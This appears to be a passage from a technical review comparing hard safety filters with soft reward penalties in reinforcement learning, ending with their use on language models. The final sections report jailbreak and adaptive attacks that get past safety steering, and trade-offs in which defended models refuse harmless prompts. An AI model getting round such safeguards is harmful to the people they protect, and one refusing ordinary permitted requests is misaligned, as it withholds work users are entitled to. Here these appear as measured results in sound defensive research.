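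*On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework* (Reis and Aguiar, 2024) changes the goal function instead. Reis and Aguiar call a goal function and a barrier compatible if the pair creates no stable resting point other than the target. In the earlier simulation, replacing the 6 in V with any number between 0 and 3 would make the point above the disc unstable. They derive conditions for compatibility, and a way to compute a compatible goal function from an incompatible one, for quadratic functions and certain simple classes of dynamics. Their controller reshapes the goal function smoothly as the agent moves.

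Chen and colleagues tune the nominal policy, the barrier rate and the weighting of corrections together. They simulate filtered paths from many starting points and adjust the parameters to bring the agent closer to its target. To keep the nominal policy stabilising, each update uses the safe gradient flow that Mestres and colleagues developed for training. In obstacle-avoidance experiments, the tuning removed unwanted stable resting points, and the filter kept the agent safe throughout. The method covers only linear systems with linear nominal policies.

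A policy can guarantee success from every starting point only if it is discontinuous. Matias and Silvestre enclose the obstacle in a convex polygon, or its equivalent in higher dimensions. The agent only has to stay on the outer side of one edge at a time, and it heads for a temporary target on that side. Because there is a single flat boundary and the target is on the permitted side, they can choose goal and barrier conditions that do not conflict. When the agent gets close to the temporary target, a switching rule picks the next edge and target, and the last target is the real one. The agent must remember which edge is active, and it cannot use the safe space between the polygon and the obstacle.

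### The penalty problem that a filter solves

A filter and a planner can also produce the same path at finite settings. With α = 5, the filtered command in the recurring example is k(x) = min(2 − x, 5(1 − x)). A planning agent that minimises the integral of ½u² + ½k(x)² follows exactly this command, because the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation gives it a speed of |k(x)|. The agent never crosses x = 1, even though its objective contains no constraint.

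However, a designer would not write down this objective unprompted. Its position cost is ½(2 − x)² up to x = 0.75, as before, but then drops steeply to zero at x = 1 and rises again beyond that. In effect, the target has moved from x = 2 to the limit, and finding this cost requires knowing the filter's command in advance.

The search for an objective that a given policy already optimises is called inverse optimality, and the control theorist Miroslav Krstic has applied it to safety filters. The useful version puts a price on the correction v that the filter adds to the nominal action. As before, let b be the effect of the action on dh/dt and let the quadratic program's correction be μb, with μ positive while the filter is active. Consider an agent that maximises:

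h at the end of the run + ∫ [ αh − |v|²/(4μ) ] dt

The filter chooses μ so that dh/dt = −αh − μ|b|² + b·v. Substituting this and completing the square turns the objective into:

h(0) − ∫ |v − 2μb|²/(4μ) dt

The best correction is therefore v = 2μb, twice what the quadratic program would apply. The doubled filter solves a soft problem over the whole time it is active. This problem rewards the agent for its safety margin and penalizes it for interfering with the nominal policy. The penalty for a given correction is smallest where μ is largest, which is where the nominal action violates the constraint most.

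The extra correction makes the agent more cautious. With α = 5, the recurring agent under the doubled filter stops at x = 0.89 instead of approaching x = 1. The ordinary filter also solves a problem of this kind, but the same calculation adds ½μ|b|² to the reward. Few designers would deliberately choose that objective, because it rewards the agent for being in places where its nominal policy is dangerous.

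### From value functions to barriers

Penalties can also lead to barrier functions. When the one-off penalty for failure exceeds the threshold that Massiani and colleagues derived, every doomed state has a lower value than every state in the viability kernel. Subtracting the lowest value in the kernel from the value function therefore gives a candidate for h that is nonnegative on the kernel and negative at every doomed state. This candidate is a control barrier function if it is smooth and falls to zero at the kernel's edge with a nonzero slope, and if the kernel is closed and bounded.

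The smoothness condition is easy to violate. Suppose that in the recurring example crossing x = 1 counts as failure, the reward is −½(x − 2)² per second and the horizon is 1 second. Within the safe set, the value function rises to its maximum of −0.5 at x = 1, the closest the agent can safely get to its target. Just beyond that point, it drops abruptly to −p, where p is the penalty. An agent that follows this value function is safe, but a filter could not use the function to slow another policy down gradually.

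A barrier function also does not depend on the task, so it can protect any nominal policy. A safe value function is specific to one reward function, so the agent has to learn a new value function if the task changes. However, Massiani and colleagues expect ordinary reinforcement learning to be able to find a safe value function, whereas designing a valid barrier function is often as hard as designing an optimal controller.

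### A budget for violations

Reachability analysis traditionally treats every limit as hard. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems* (Mballo, Lee and Tomlin, 2025) extends it to limits that are soft by nature, such as a helicopter engine's torque limit, which a pilot may have to exceed during a forced landing even though this causes extra wear.

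The designer sets a budget of Q seconds for violating the soft constraints. A state belongs to the computed set if, despite any bounded disturbance, the agent can reach its target from there before a deadline, never violate the hard constraints, stay within the budget and satisfy the soft constraints on arrival. When Q is zero, this is the classical set, in which every constraint is hard. The proof relies on the path being continuous, because an agent that leaves a closed set along such a path spends some positive time outside it.

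Suppose the disc in the earlier example is rough ground instead of a solid obstacle, and the agent has a top speed of 1 and a deadline of 4.2 seconds. Going around takes 4.51 seconds, so (4, 0) is outside the set for Q = 0. Driving straight through takes 4 seconds, 2 of them on the disc, so (4, 0) is inside the set for Q = 2.

This budget is stricter than the one in a constrained Markov decision process because it holds on every path, not just on average. But it counts only how long a violation lasts, so a deep violation uses no more of the budget than a shallow one of the same length. A penalty, by contrast, usually grows with depth.

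To compute the set, Mballo and colleagues add a state variable that tracks how long the agent has been in violation. This variable's rate of change jumps at the soft limit, which can make the value function discontinuous, so they approximate it with a family of continuous functions. They applied the method to the landing of a simple point-mass vehicle and the emergency descent of an aircraft without working engines, both in wind. The extra variable makes an already heavy grid computation heavier, since dividing the budget into 100 levels multiplies the number of grid points by 100.

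## What happens when each is used to train and deploy a learning agent?

A learning agent starts with a poor policy and tries many actions that it will later abandon. The designer therefore has to decide what constrains the agent while it learns as well as afterwards. There are four common arrangements:

| Arrangement | During exploration | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in training only | No guarantee | No guarantee for a neural-network policy |
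| Filter in training and deployment | Safe if the filter's assumptions hold | Safe if the filter's assumptions hold |
| Filter in training, removed at deployment | Safe if the filter's assumptions hold | No guarantee |
| Penalty and filter together | Safe if the filter's assumptions hold | Safe only while the filter stays on |

A large enough penalty can make the best policy safe, but it doesn't restrict the policies that the agent tries during training. A filter keeps the agent safe under any policy, including a random one.

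*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Rabiee and Safari, 2023) lets part of the filter learn during exploration. Its example is a pendulum with limited torque, whose initial safe region is small and built from hand-designed emergency policies. A neural network learns another emergency policy, which the filter simulates before relying on it. The filter falls back on the hand-designed policies while the network is poor, and the region that the agent may explore grows as the network improves. No violations occurred during training.

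### How an agent comes to depend on its filter

Suppose the recurring agent follows the policy u = θ − x, where training adjusts θ, and a filter with α = 5 corrects its actions. In an episode that starts at x = 0.9, every θ above 1.4 produces the same path, because the filter replaces the command with 5(1 − x) from the start. The agent therefore earns the same reward with θ = 2 as with θ = 20. Without the filter, it would come to rest at x = 2 and x = 20 respectively.

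Episodes that start at x = 0 make this worse. A larger θ brings the agent to the limit sooner, which earns more reward, so training pushes θ up to 5. Beyond that value, the filter acts from the start and increasing θ further has no effect. The filtered agent never crosses the limit, but it has learned a more dangerous policy than the nominal one.

*Guided by Guardrails* (Guerrier, Soma and colleagues, 2025) reports this dependence in a robot that had to drive to a goal past an obstacle. The robot moved at a fixed speed and learned only how to steer, but the filter could also slow it down. Reaching the goal earned 10 points and hitting the obstacle lost 10, but a collision did not end the episode. The researchers trained each version with ten random seeds.

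With the filter on, the agent learned to reach the goal within about a million steps. With the filter off after training, it drove through the obstacle, in simulation and on a real four-wheeled robot. Its critic gave high values to positions inside the obstacle because the filter had always kept the agent out, so it had never lost points there.

An agent trained with a penalty but no filter to correct its actions did no better. It lost reward whenever its action differed from the one the filter would have chosen, but it did not learn to reach the goal or avoid the obstacle. An agent trained with only the ordinary rewards also failed to reach the goal, which Guerrier and colleagues attribute to the large losses that accumulate around the obstacle when collisions do not end the episode.

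In the version that worked best, the robot carried out a weighted average of the filter's action and the agent's, and the filter's weight fell gradually to zero during training. The agent first learned to reach the goal and then to avoid the obstacle, and by the end it did both without the filter.

However, the guarantee no longer holds once blending begins. If θ = 2 and the recurring agent's command is 90% the filter's and 10% its own, the agent comes to rest at x = 1.02. This method therefore suits training in a simulator better than on a machine that must not fail.

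Agents do not always come to rely on their filters. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a filter that looks several steps ahead changed an agent's commands to a drifting car heavily at first and much less later. Large tracking errors could still end an episode while the filter was active, so the agent had a reason to improve its own commands.

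### Which action gets the credit

When a filter changes an action, the learner can record either the proposed action or the executed one. Suppose the agent in the running example is at x = 0.9 and proposes a speed of 1.1, which the filter reduces to 0.5. If the critic records the outcome under 1.1, it learns that proposing 1.1 here leads to a slow and safe approach, which is true only while the filter is on. If it records the outcome under 0.5, what it learns is true with or without the filter, but it learns nothing about what a speed of 1.1 would do.

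*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of building this choice into an algorithm. The first treats the filter as part of the environment, so the critic rates proposed actions. The learning algorithm stays the same and keeps any convergence guarantees it had. The second makes the filter the last layer of the policy, so the critic rates executed actions. Training then differentiates through the filter to calculate how changing the proposed action would change the executed one.

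Under mild assumptions, both methods have the same best achievable values. But both suffer from action aliasing, the paper's term for the filter turning many unsafe proposals into the same safe action. With the filter inside the policy, the learning signal loses its component in the direction of the correction. In the recurring example the whole signal is lost, because the filter's command 5(1 − x) does not depend on θ. An agent moving in a plane could still learn how to move along the edge of an obstacle, but not to stop pushing against it.

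When the filter is part of the environment, aliasing affects the policy only through the critic's estimates. In the paper's experiments, aliasing did less harm in this setup than when the filter was part of the policy.

The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. For the recurring agent, let this penalty be c times the squared difference between the proposed and executed speeds. The agent's long-run average reward is the same for every θ above 1, because the filter always brings the agent to x = 1. The penalty is smallest at θ = 1. With θ below 1, the agent stays short of the limit and earns less. So θ = 1 is the best choice for any positive c, and the resulting policy, u = 1 − x, is safe even without the filter.

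Even a small penalty is enough here, unlike the earlier quadratic penalty on violations, because the filter removes any gain from going over the limit. (An agent that discounts future reward would settle somewhat above θ = 1, because a larger θ still gets it to the limit sooner.)

The new policy is also slower, taking 4.61 seconds to reach x = 0.99, compared with 1.11 seconds for the filtered nominal policy. This is partly because the agent has only one number to adjust, whereas a neural network could learn to start fast and brake later.

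Markgraf and colleagues adapted this kind of penalty to the version with the filter inside the policy. With suitable remedies, that version matched or outperformed the other in a range of environments.

*GUARDIAN* (Cai, Zhang et al., 2025) instead stores only the executed action in the agent's memory of its new experience, and considers only safe actions when estimating the value of the next state. It proves that such estimates converge to the best value achievable with safe actions. The new data contain no unsafe proposals and so cannot discourage the agent from making them, which means the agent still needs its filter after training.

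### CBF-RL

CBF-RL, the method of Yang and colleagues, trains an agent with both a filter and a penalty so that it can later act without the filter. The filter uses the earlier formula for the nearest permitted action. For an agent that sets its velocity v, any v that breaks the barrier condition ∇h·v ≥ −αh becomes:

v_safe = v − ∇h·(∇h·v + αh)/|∇h|²

The formula replaces a numerical solver with a few multiplications, which helps because the researchers train 4,096 simulated agents in parallel.

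The penalty uses the same quantities:

r_cbf = min(∇h·v + αh, 0) + exp(−|v − v_safe|²/σ²) − 1

Both terms are zero when the proposed velocity is permitted. The first falls in proportion to how far the proposal violates the barrier condition. The second depends on the size of the correction and never falls below −1. If the recurring agent proposes u = 1 at x = 1, the filter reduces this to zero. With σ = 0.5, the two terms are then −1 and −0.98. The agent carries out v_safe, but its reward depends on the velocity it proposed.

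This penalty also applies before the agent reaches its limit. At x = 0.9 and α = 5, it discourages any speed above 0.5, although the agent is still in the safe set. A penalty on position alone would be zero there.

To separate the effects of the filter and the penalty, Yang and colleagues trained four versions of an agent that had to reach a goal in a plane without hitting obstacles or walls. The start, goal and obstacles varied at random. All four versions lost 1 point for a collision, and those with the barrier penalty also received 100 times r_cbf at each step. The table shows how often each version succeeded in 1,000 new environments.

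| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty and filter | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

The filter-only agent did worse without its filter than an agent that had never had one, which fits the recurring example. The penalty accounts for almost all of the success without a filter. Chance alone could produce the difference between 92.7% and 91.9% in 1,000 tests.

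The filter's clearest benefit came during training, when both filtered versions avoided violations and learned faster. Training with the filter may also make the final policy more robust. In tests with random disturbances to the agent's velocity, the version trained with both the filter and the penalty succeeded 91.7% of the time with its filter removed, compared with 87.6% for the penalty-only version.

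Removing the filter also removes the formal guarantee. The earlier bound on violations between time steps assumes that every executed action satisfies the barrier condition, and a neural network trained to satisfy it may still violate it in some states. The agent trained with both failed in 73 of 1,000 tests without its filter and in 10 with it.

Yang and colleagues then applied the method to a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. The policy controls 12 lower-body joints, but the barriers use much simpler models. For obstacles, h is the distance between the robot and the obstacle, and the barrier limits the velocity of the robot's body. For stairs, h is the distance between the swinging foot and the riser of the next step, to keep the robot from catching its toes.

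They trained the robot entirely in simulation and deployed it without a filter. They say they left the filter out because the robot's estimates of its own state are noisy and because it has little time and computing power for each decision.

When the operator commanded the robot to walk into an obstacle, it changed its velocity and went around. It also climbed stairs indoors and outdoors without seeing them, using the sensors in its body. It climbed steps 0.3 metres high, on which a policy trained without the method stumbled.

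These are demonstrations and do not include a failure rate over repeated trials. The stair policy's training also changed the reward for lifting the feet and added a penalty on the force at the swinging foot, so the comparison on high steps does not isolate the effect of the barrier.

Other designers leave out the filter because there are too many constraints. In *Beyond Safety Filtering*, Xu and Alrifaee (2026) study automated vehicles at a four-way intersection, where each vehicle's safe actions depend on what the others do. A filter would have to solve a large joint problem at every step, so Xu and Alrifaee instead turn the barrier conditions into a penalty during training and use no filter. Vehicles trained this way scored higher on a combined measure of completed journeys, collisions and comfort than vehicles trained with penalties on distance or time to collision. The result was also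 less sensitive to the penalty's settings. The comparison shows that a barrier condition makes a good penalty, but it does not test that penalty against a filter.

### When a filter need not reduce performance

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter does not reduce the reward an agent can eventually achieve, although engineers often assume that a filter hinders learning. A perfect filter allows every action after which the agent can still avoid failure forever, and replaces any other action with one of these.

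The filter makes every policy safe and leaves policies that were already safe unchanged, so the best filtered policy is exactly as good as the best safe policy. Any algorithm that converges in ordinary environments of this type also converges in the filtered one, because the filter only changes how the environment responds.

The theorem assumes that each episode starts in the viability kernel, that rewards are bounded and that the filter never changes. The agent must also keep the same filter at deployment. The result applies only to the executed policy, so the unfiltered policy may still be dangerous.

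Barrier filters are usually not perfect. In the recurring example, the best safe path reaches x = 1 in finite time, which the barrier condition forbids for every constant α. The loss is small in this example, but it can be much larger when the filter's safe set covers only part of the kernel.

Oh and colleagues tested two filters on a simulated car, with five random seeds per method. One filter simulated an emergency manoeuvre before allowing each action, and the other relied on a neural network's estimate of safety. They compared the filters with two soft methods. The first ended an episode after a violation, which acts as a penalty because the agent loses its future reward. The second, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), limited violations on average.

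The filter that simulated an emergency manoeuvre had no violations during training in either task. The neural filter had some, but fewer than either soft method. When the car had to reach a goal, the filtered agents and the agent with early termination earned about the same reward. CPO eventually reached that level too, but needed much more training.

When the car had to circle quickly inside a wall, the agent with the simulating filter learned fastest and received the most reward. This is likely because an unfiltered agent driving fast near a wall has many useless crashes, which the filter prevents. In the first task, the car could often reach its goal without going near an obstacle, so the filter saved less time.

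Some newer methods relax the requirement of a fixed filter. *FAITH* (2026) trains the filter alongside the policy but keeps it fixed during each policy update. The task reward contains no safety term, and old unsafe experiences stay in memory so that the filter keeps training on them. For robots in a competitive game, *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes it as critical to use the same filter in training and deployment. The agent learns strategies that avoid needless corrections because it experienced during training how those corrections affect its play.

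### When a penalty beats a filter

A valid filter can still perform worse than a penalty. Yun and colleagues compared both kinds of method on the two tasks described earlier, lane keeping and a quadrotor loop under a ceiling. In each task, the agent had to follow a path that was designed to leave the safe set. They trained each method with ten seeds and tested every seed in 1,000 episodes. The backup filters in the table simulate an emergency policy before allowing an action. The errors are averages over the middle half of the seeds.

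| Method | Lane error | Safe episodes | Quadrotor error | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low penalty | 0.53 m | 1.8% | 1.00 m | 47.3% |
| High penalty | 1.11 m | 100% | 1.14 m | 99.9% |
| Lagrange multiplier | 0.52 m | 30.0% | 1.94 m | 58.6% |
| CBF-RL, filter kept on | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m | 100% |
| Backup filter, hand-designed policy | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m | 100% |
| Backup filter, learned policy | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m | 100% |

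The high penalty was as safe as the barrier filter in lane keeping and almost as safe on the quadrotor, where its worst violation was 4 millimetres. In both tasks, the agent followed the path much more closely with the penalty than with the barrier filter. On the quadrotor, the penalty let the agent tilt away from the ceiling, which the barrier filter could not do.

But the penalty had to be high enough, and only testing could show whether it was. With the low penalty, fewer than 2% of lane-keeping episodes were safe, and the worst exceeded the limit by more than 8 metres. The filter's guarantee holds before any test, as long as the model of the dynamics is accurate and the filter acts often enough.

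The learned backup filter gave the best combination of safety and tracking, even on the quadrotor, which has ten state variables. On one graphics processor, training took 40 minutes for the quadrotor's emergency policy and 12.75 hours for its main policy. After training, each decision took 0.62 milliseconds.

Including two walls in addition to the ceiling nearly tripled the number of conditions the filter had to check, from 110 to 312. Training the main policy took only 12.8% longer, and each decision about 32% longer. All 10,000 test episodes remained safe.

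Yun and colleagues also varied when the quadrotor's filter was active. When they trained the agent with the filter and then removed it, no episode was safe. The agent had learned to follow a path that crossed the ceiling, and only the filter had stopped it. When they trained the agent without the filter and added it afterwards, every episode was safe, but the tracking errors were 41 to 45% larger.

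### Should designers combine them?

In a review first published in 2025 and updated in 2026, Kushwaha and Biron recommend pairing soft penalties during training with a hard filter at run time. In the studies they cover, filtered agents typically had violation rates at or near zero after training, compared with 1 to 10% for agents trained with reward penalties. Filters reduced the experience needed to reach a given level of safety by 30 to 60%, while penalties reduced it by 10 to 25%. They treat these figures as guidance only, because the studies used different tasks, limits and measures.

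The CBF-RL experiments support the advice, mainly for designers who expect the filter to fail occasionally or have to remove it. Adding the penalty raised success only from 98.8% to 99.0% while the filter was on, but from 38.7% to 92.7% once it was turned off. If the filter is reliable and permissive, the theorem of Oh and colleagues implies that the agent can reach the best safe performance without the penalty.

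The advice is weaker if it means using the filter only at run time. The quadrotor trained without its filter and deployed with it was safe but tracked its path much less accurately, and an agent without a filter can also violate its limits while it learns. In the obstacle task of Guerrier and colleagues, the agent with a penalty and no filter did not learn the task. These results favour using the same filter in training and deployment, with a penalty on its corrections during training.

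*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) applies this combination to a simulated four-legged robot. A neural network predicts whether the robot will stay upright over the next several steps, and a filter adjusts actions that would lower this prediction. An extra term in training encourages the policy to need fewer adjustments. Under noise, pushes and changes of terrain, the robot had fewer catastrophic failures than robots trained with randomised conditions alone or with a filter that looked only one step ahead. Because the filter relies on a learned prediction, it does not provide a hard guarantee.

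Penalising corrections also has a drawback when the filter is too restrictive, because the policy learns the same restrictions. Suppose the recurring agent trains with α = 1 and learns to propose only what that filter permits, which in this case is u = 1 − x everywhere, not only near the limit. If the designer later installs a filter with α = 20, the agent still takes 4.61 seconds to reach x = 0.99, because the new filter never corrects it. The original nominal policy would get there in 0.72 seconds under the new filter.

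## How far do these methods carry over to language models?

In the experiments so far, a sensor or simulator could usually measure the safety variable, such as a position or a speed. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and no instrument measures how harmful a text is. The designer therefore has to choose what counts as the state and the action, and where the safety function h comes from.

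Recent methods differ in what they control. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) corrects the model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it reads and writes. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) replaces an agent's whole actions, such as a command to a car. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) chooses between possible continuations of the text.

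| Method | State | Action | Safety function |
|---|---|---|---|
| BarrierSteer | Activations at one layer | A change to those activations | A network trained on safe and unsafe answers |
| ReGuard | A text description of the situation | A command or piece of advice | A measured distance from failure |
| InferenceGuard | The text so far and a remaining harm budget | The next token | The remaining budget, according to a learned cost model |

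The earlier proofs relied on known dynamics and a correct h. The dynamics of the text are trivial, since each new token goes at the end. But nobody can write down how a token affects later harm, which may depend on how a user or a website responds. If a learned h is wrong, a proof that it stays positive does not show that the text is harmless.

Continuous time is also hard to carry over. Many modern networks are residual, meaning that each layer adds a correction to its input, much as a numerical solver adds a small step to the solution of a differential equation. Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning from a control vantage point*, explain that a deep enough residual network with small steps can follow a continuous path as closely as desired. However, time here is depth in the network, and the control input is the network's weights, so adding layers does not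 make the jump from one token to the next any smaller.

### A penalty on harmful answers

Safety training is the soft route. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to score highly on a reward model, a network that has learned which answers people prefer. Safe RLHF adds a cost model, which has learned to score harm. As *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes it, training then maximises average helpfulness while keeping average harm below a threshold d. A multiplier combines the two:

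average helpfulness − λ·(average harm − d)

This is a CMDP constraint, so harmless answers can offset harmful ones. According to *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), designers of large models commonly set such weights by hand and keep them fixed.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, compare Safe RLHF's adaptive multiplier with a fixed weight. Their method, CS-RLHF, applies a kinked penalty to the average:

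average helpfulness − λ·max(0, average harm − d)

They prove that average harm exceeds the threshold by at most ε if the weight λ is at least R/ε, where R is the largest possible helpfulness score. For R = 1 and ε = 0.01, this guarantee requires a λ of at least 100, but in practice they use a moderate weight chosen by experiment. The proof assumes that scores are never negative. If scores can fall to −R, the same argument requires λ to be at least 2R/ε.

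On 120 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safety training, the CS-RLHF model gave 14 unsafe answers and the Safe RLHF model gave 98. However, CS-RLHF's own cost model scored these answers, and human judges saw a much smaller difference. On 1,172 prompts, they found the CS-RLHF answer less harmful in 677 cases and the Safe RLHF answer less harmful in 455. They found the CS-RLHF answer more helpful in 602 cases and the Safe RLHF answer more helpful in 503.

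The two models also trained with different cost models, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the weight. In another experiment, Pandit and colleagues changed only λ. An adaptive λ between 3 and 10 made nearly half of the unsafe jailbreak answers safe. Fixing λ at 30 made every answer safe but many of them much less helpful. The fixed weight was at least three times as large as the adaptive one, so the difference may come from its size rather than from being fixed.

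An adaptive weight can also have no effect on training. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, generates a group of answers to each prompt and scores each answer by how far its reward is from the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a harmful prompt produces one safe answer with a reward of 0 and one unsafe answer with a reward of −(1 + λ), where λ is the adaptive weight. The scores are +1 and −1 whether λ is 1, which gives rewards of 0 and −2, or 9, which gives rewards of 0 and −10.

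*Safety as a Budget* (2026) identifies this problem when training models that handle both images and text, and solves it by leaving out the division. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* keeps the division but applies it to helpfulness and harm separately, before weighting them.

A single weight also applies equally to all prompts. In *Every Sample Counts* (2026), a fixed penalty for Llama2-7B suppressed refusals too strongly on safe prompts and had too little effect on unsafe ones. Adjusting the weight to satisfy an average constraint made the model more likely to refuse unsafe prompts, but unevenly. A separate constraint for each training example achieved a refusal rate of 99.8%, but the model's answers to ordinary instructions then won only 45.0% of comparisons with the original model's.

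### Barriers on a model's activations

BarrierSteer corrects the model as it generates text, without retraining it. To build h, Tran and colleagues record the activations at the model's 20th layer after every token of many safe and unsafe answers. They label each recording according to the whole answer, so even the harmless opening words of an unsafe answer count as unsafe. They then train a small neural network to output positive values for safe activations and negative values for unsafe ones.

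During writing, this network rates the activations z at each token. If the rating is negative, the filter treats the latest change in the activations as the nominal action and solves:

minimise |u − (z_t − z_{t−1})|² subject to ∇h(z_t)·u ≥ −αh(z_t)

The corrected activations are z_{t−1} + u, and the model continues from there. This is the earlier safety filter for an agent that sets its own velocity, with a time step of one token. Computing the correction with a direct formula takes 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token on a small model. The closest earlier method, which searches for a correction numerically, takes 140 to 191 milliseconds.

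Suppose the recurring agent jumps from x = 0.9 to x = 1.2 in one step, so that h = −0.2. With α = 0.01, the filter requires u ≤ −0.002 and puts the agent at x = 0.898. With α = 1, it puts the agent at x = 0.7. This filter acts only once the agent has crossed the limit, so a larger α makes it more cautious, whereas a larger α made the earlier filters less cautious.

Tran and colleagues prove that the corrected step satisfies the barrier inequality locally if the change over one token closely approximates how the activations move. The guarantee covers activations, not text, and they acknowledge that it depends on how well h captures the intended meaning of safety.

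The evaluation of BarrierSteer used 80 harmful behaviours that were not in the training data. The table shows results without and with the method. The familiar attacks are nine methods that also supplied training data, and the adaptive attack searches for weaknesses in the defended model.

| Model | Familiar attacks that succeed | Adaptive attacks that succeed | Harmless prompts refused | Maths score |
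|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70% → 53% | 28.0% → 32.0% | 74.2% → 73.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 20% | 20.4% → 21.0% | 64.2% → 62.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 2% | 41.6% → 43.4% | 20.9% → 20.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 25% | 27.6% → 29.4% | 24.9% → 13.0% |

The familiar attacks almost stopped working, but the adaptive attack still succeeded more than half the time on Gemma. One would expect this from an h that is accurate near its training data and less accurate elsewhere. An automated classifier judged whether each attack succeeded, so these figures include its errors.

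Qwen2's maths score fell by almost half. Three other steering methods caused a similar drop, and reducing the correction strength α to 0.001 did not prevent it, so α was probably not the cause. When Tran and colleagues increased α from 0.01 to 1 on Qwen2, the adaptive attack's success rate fell from 25% to 3%, but the model then refused 77% of harmless prompts and its general-knowledge score fell from 56% to 38%.

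The method can also combine separately trained barriers. Tran and colleagues trained one for each of 14 kinds of harm and merged them into a smooth function that never exceeds the lowest of the 14 barrier values, so if the merged function is nonnegative, every barrier is too. On Qwen2, the rate of harmful answers was 22.8% with no barrier, an average of 4.7% with a single barrier and 0.9% with all 14. All four models in the study are small, and applying the method to frontier models remains future work.

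### Replacing an unsafe action

A filter can withhold a harmful answer, but an agent that refuses to steer a moving car may crash. Pandya and colleagues therefore define failure by the outcomes of an agent's actions rather than by its text. The safety margin is the user's budget minus the cart total for a shopping agent, and the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge for a driving agent.

Their guardrail, ReGuard, learns the reachability value described earlier, the smallest future margin if the agent does its best to stay safe. It is a version of Llama-3.2-1B that reads a description of the situation and estimates this value, Q, for each proposed action. If Q is positive, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the guardrail substitutes the action with the highest Q. It learns by practising in a simulator, with the target:

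Q = (1 − γ)·m + γ·min{m, best Q at the next step}

Here m is the margin after the action. The discount factor γ helps learning converge. As γ approaches 1, the target approaches the true reachability value.

When ReGuard chose every action in the driving task, it reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A comparable guardrail with access to the simulator's exact state succeeded in 85.2% and failed in 13.2%. GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning and given only instructions, succeeded in 39.5% and failed in 59.4%.

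ReGuard correctly approved 99% of safe actions but caught only 56% of unsafe ones, because it overestimated its ability to recover afterwards. These misses are more dangerous than false alarms because they make the guardrail intervene too late.

Pandya and colleagues also tested a conventional guardrail that stops the agent when it predicts that the next action will cause a failure. This guardrail had the lowest failure rate, but only because stopping ended the simulation, and the agent reached its goal no more often than without a guardrail. Adding a separately trained recovery policy did not help much. The guardrail predicted only one step ahead, so by the time it detected danger, the agent often could not recover.

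The shopping agent had to bring a cart below $50 by removing at most five items. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, while the model ReGuard was built from succeeded with five. In a third task, the guardrail advised a driver played by another language model. The failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4%, or from 67.8% to 57.1% when the driver followed only advice that seemed urgent. The guardrail was told the correct manoeuvre, so the task tested whether it could persuade the driver.

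The approach needs a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, which many tasks for language-model agents do not have.

### What "almost surely safe" means

Ji and colleagues give each token a nonnegative harm cost and count a response as safe if its total discounted cost stays within a budget d. Safe RLHF limits only the average cost across responses, whereas an almost-sure guarantee means that a response stays within budget with probability 1.

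To guarantee that responses stay within budget, Ji and colleagues add the remaining budget z to the state. This budget starts at d, and a token with cost c changes it to (z − c)/γ, where γ is the discount factor. If the budget runs out, the response receives an infinite penalty. The researchers prove that if the best policy for this problem has a finite expected cost, it stays within budget almost surely, because any positive probability of an infinite penalty would make the expected cost infinite.

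The practical version, InferenceGuard, replaces the infinite penalty with a large number and searches a limited set of continuations. It repeatedly samples several blocks of text and keeps the best, so it can miss a safe response even if one exists. When it cannot score unfinished text directly, a small network predicts from the activations whether the budget will last.

With a budget of 10, 91.04% of responses from Alpaca-7B, which has no safety training, stayed within budget, compared with 100% from Beaver-7B, which has had safety training. Both figures come from the learned cost model that also defines the constraint, so a harmful response to which the model assigns a low cost would still meet the theorem's definition of safety. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks, which might exploit such errors, to future work.

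### When the safety function is wrong

Suppose the designer in the recurring example has learned the safety function 1.3 − x, although the true one is 1 − x. A filter based on the learned function works as proved and lets the agent settle at x = 1.3. A sufficiently large kinked penalty based on the same function has the same result. In both cases the agent is 0.3 beyond the true limit, but the designer records no violations.

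Learned measures of harm can differ by far more than this. Pandit and colleagues had two cost models rate the same 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF model. Safe RLHF's cost model rated 94 answers safe, while theirs rated 786 safe, and human experts agreed with 714 of those 786 ratings. In another test, Safe RLHF's cost model rated advice to call a locksmith as unsafe, apparently because the answer mentioned picking a lock.

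They trace part of the problem to how Safe RLHF trains its cost model. With K answers, there are K(K − 1)/2 comparisons of which answer is more harmful, but only K labels of safe or unsafe. The comparisons can therefore outweigh the labels, and the model can score a safe answer as unsafe because other answers are even safer. In their example, this happens with just five answers.

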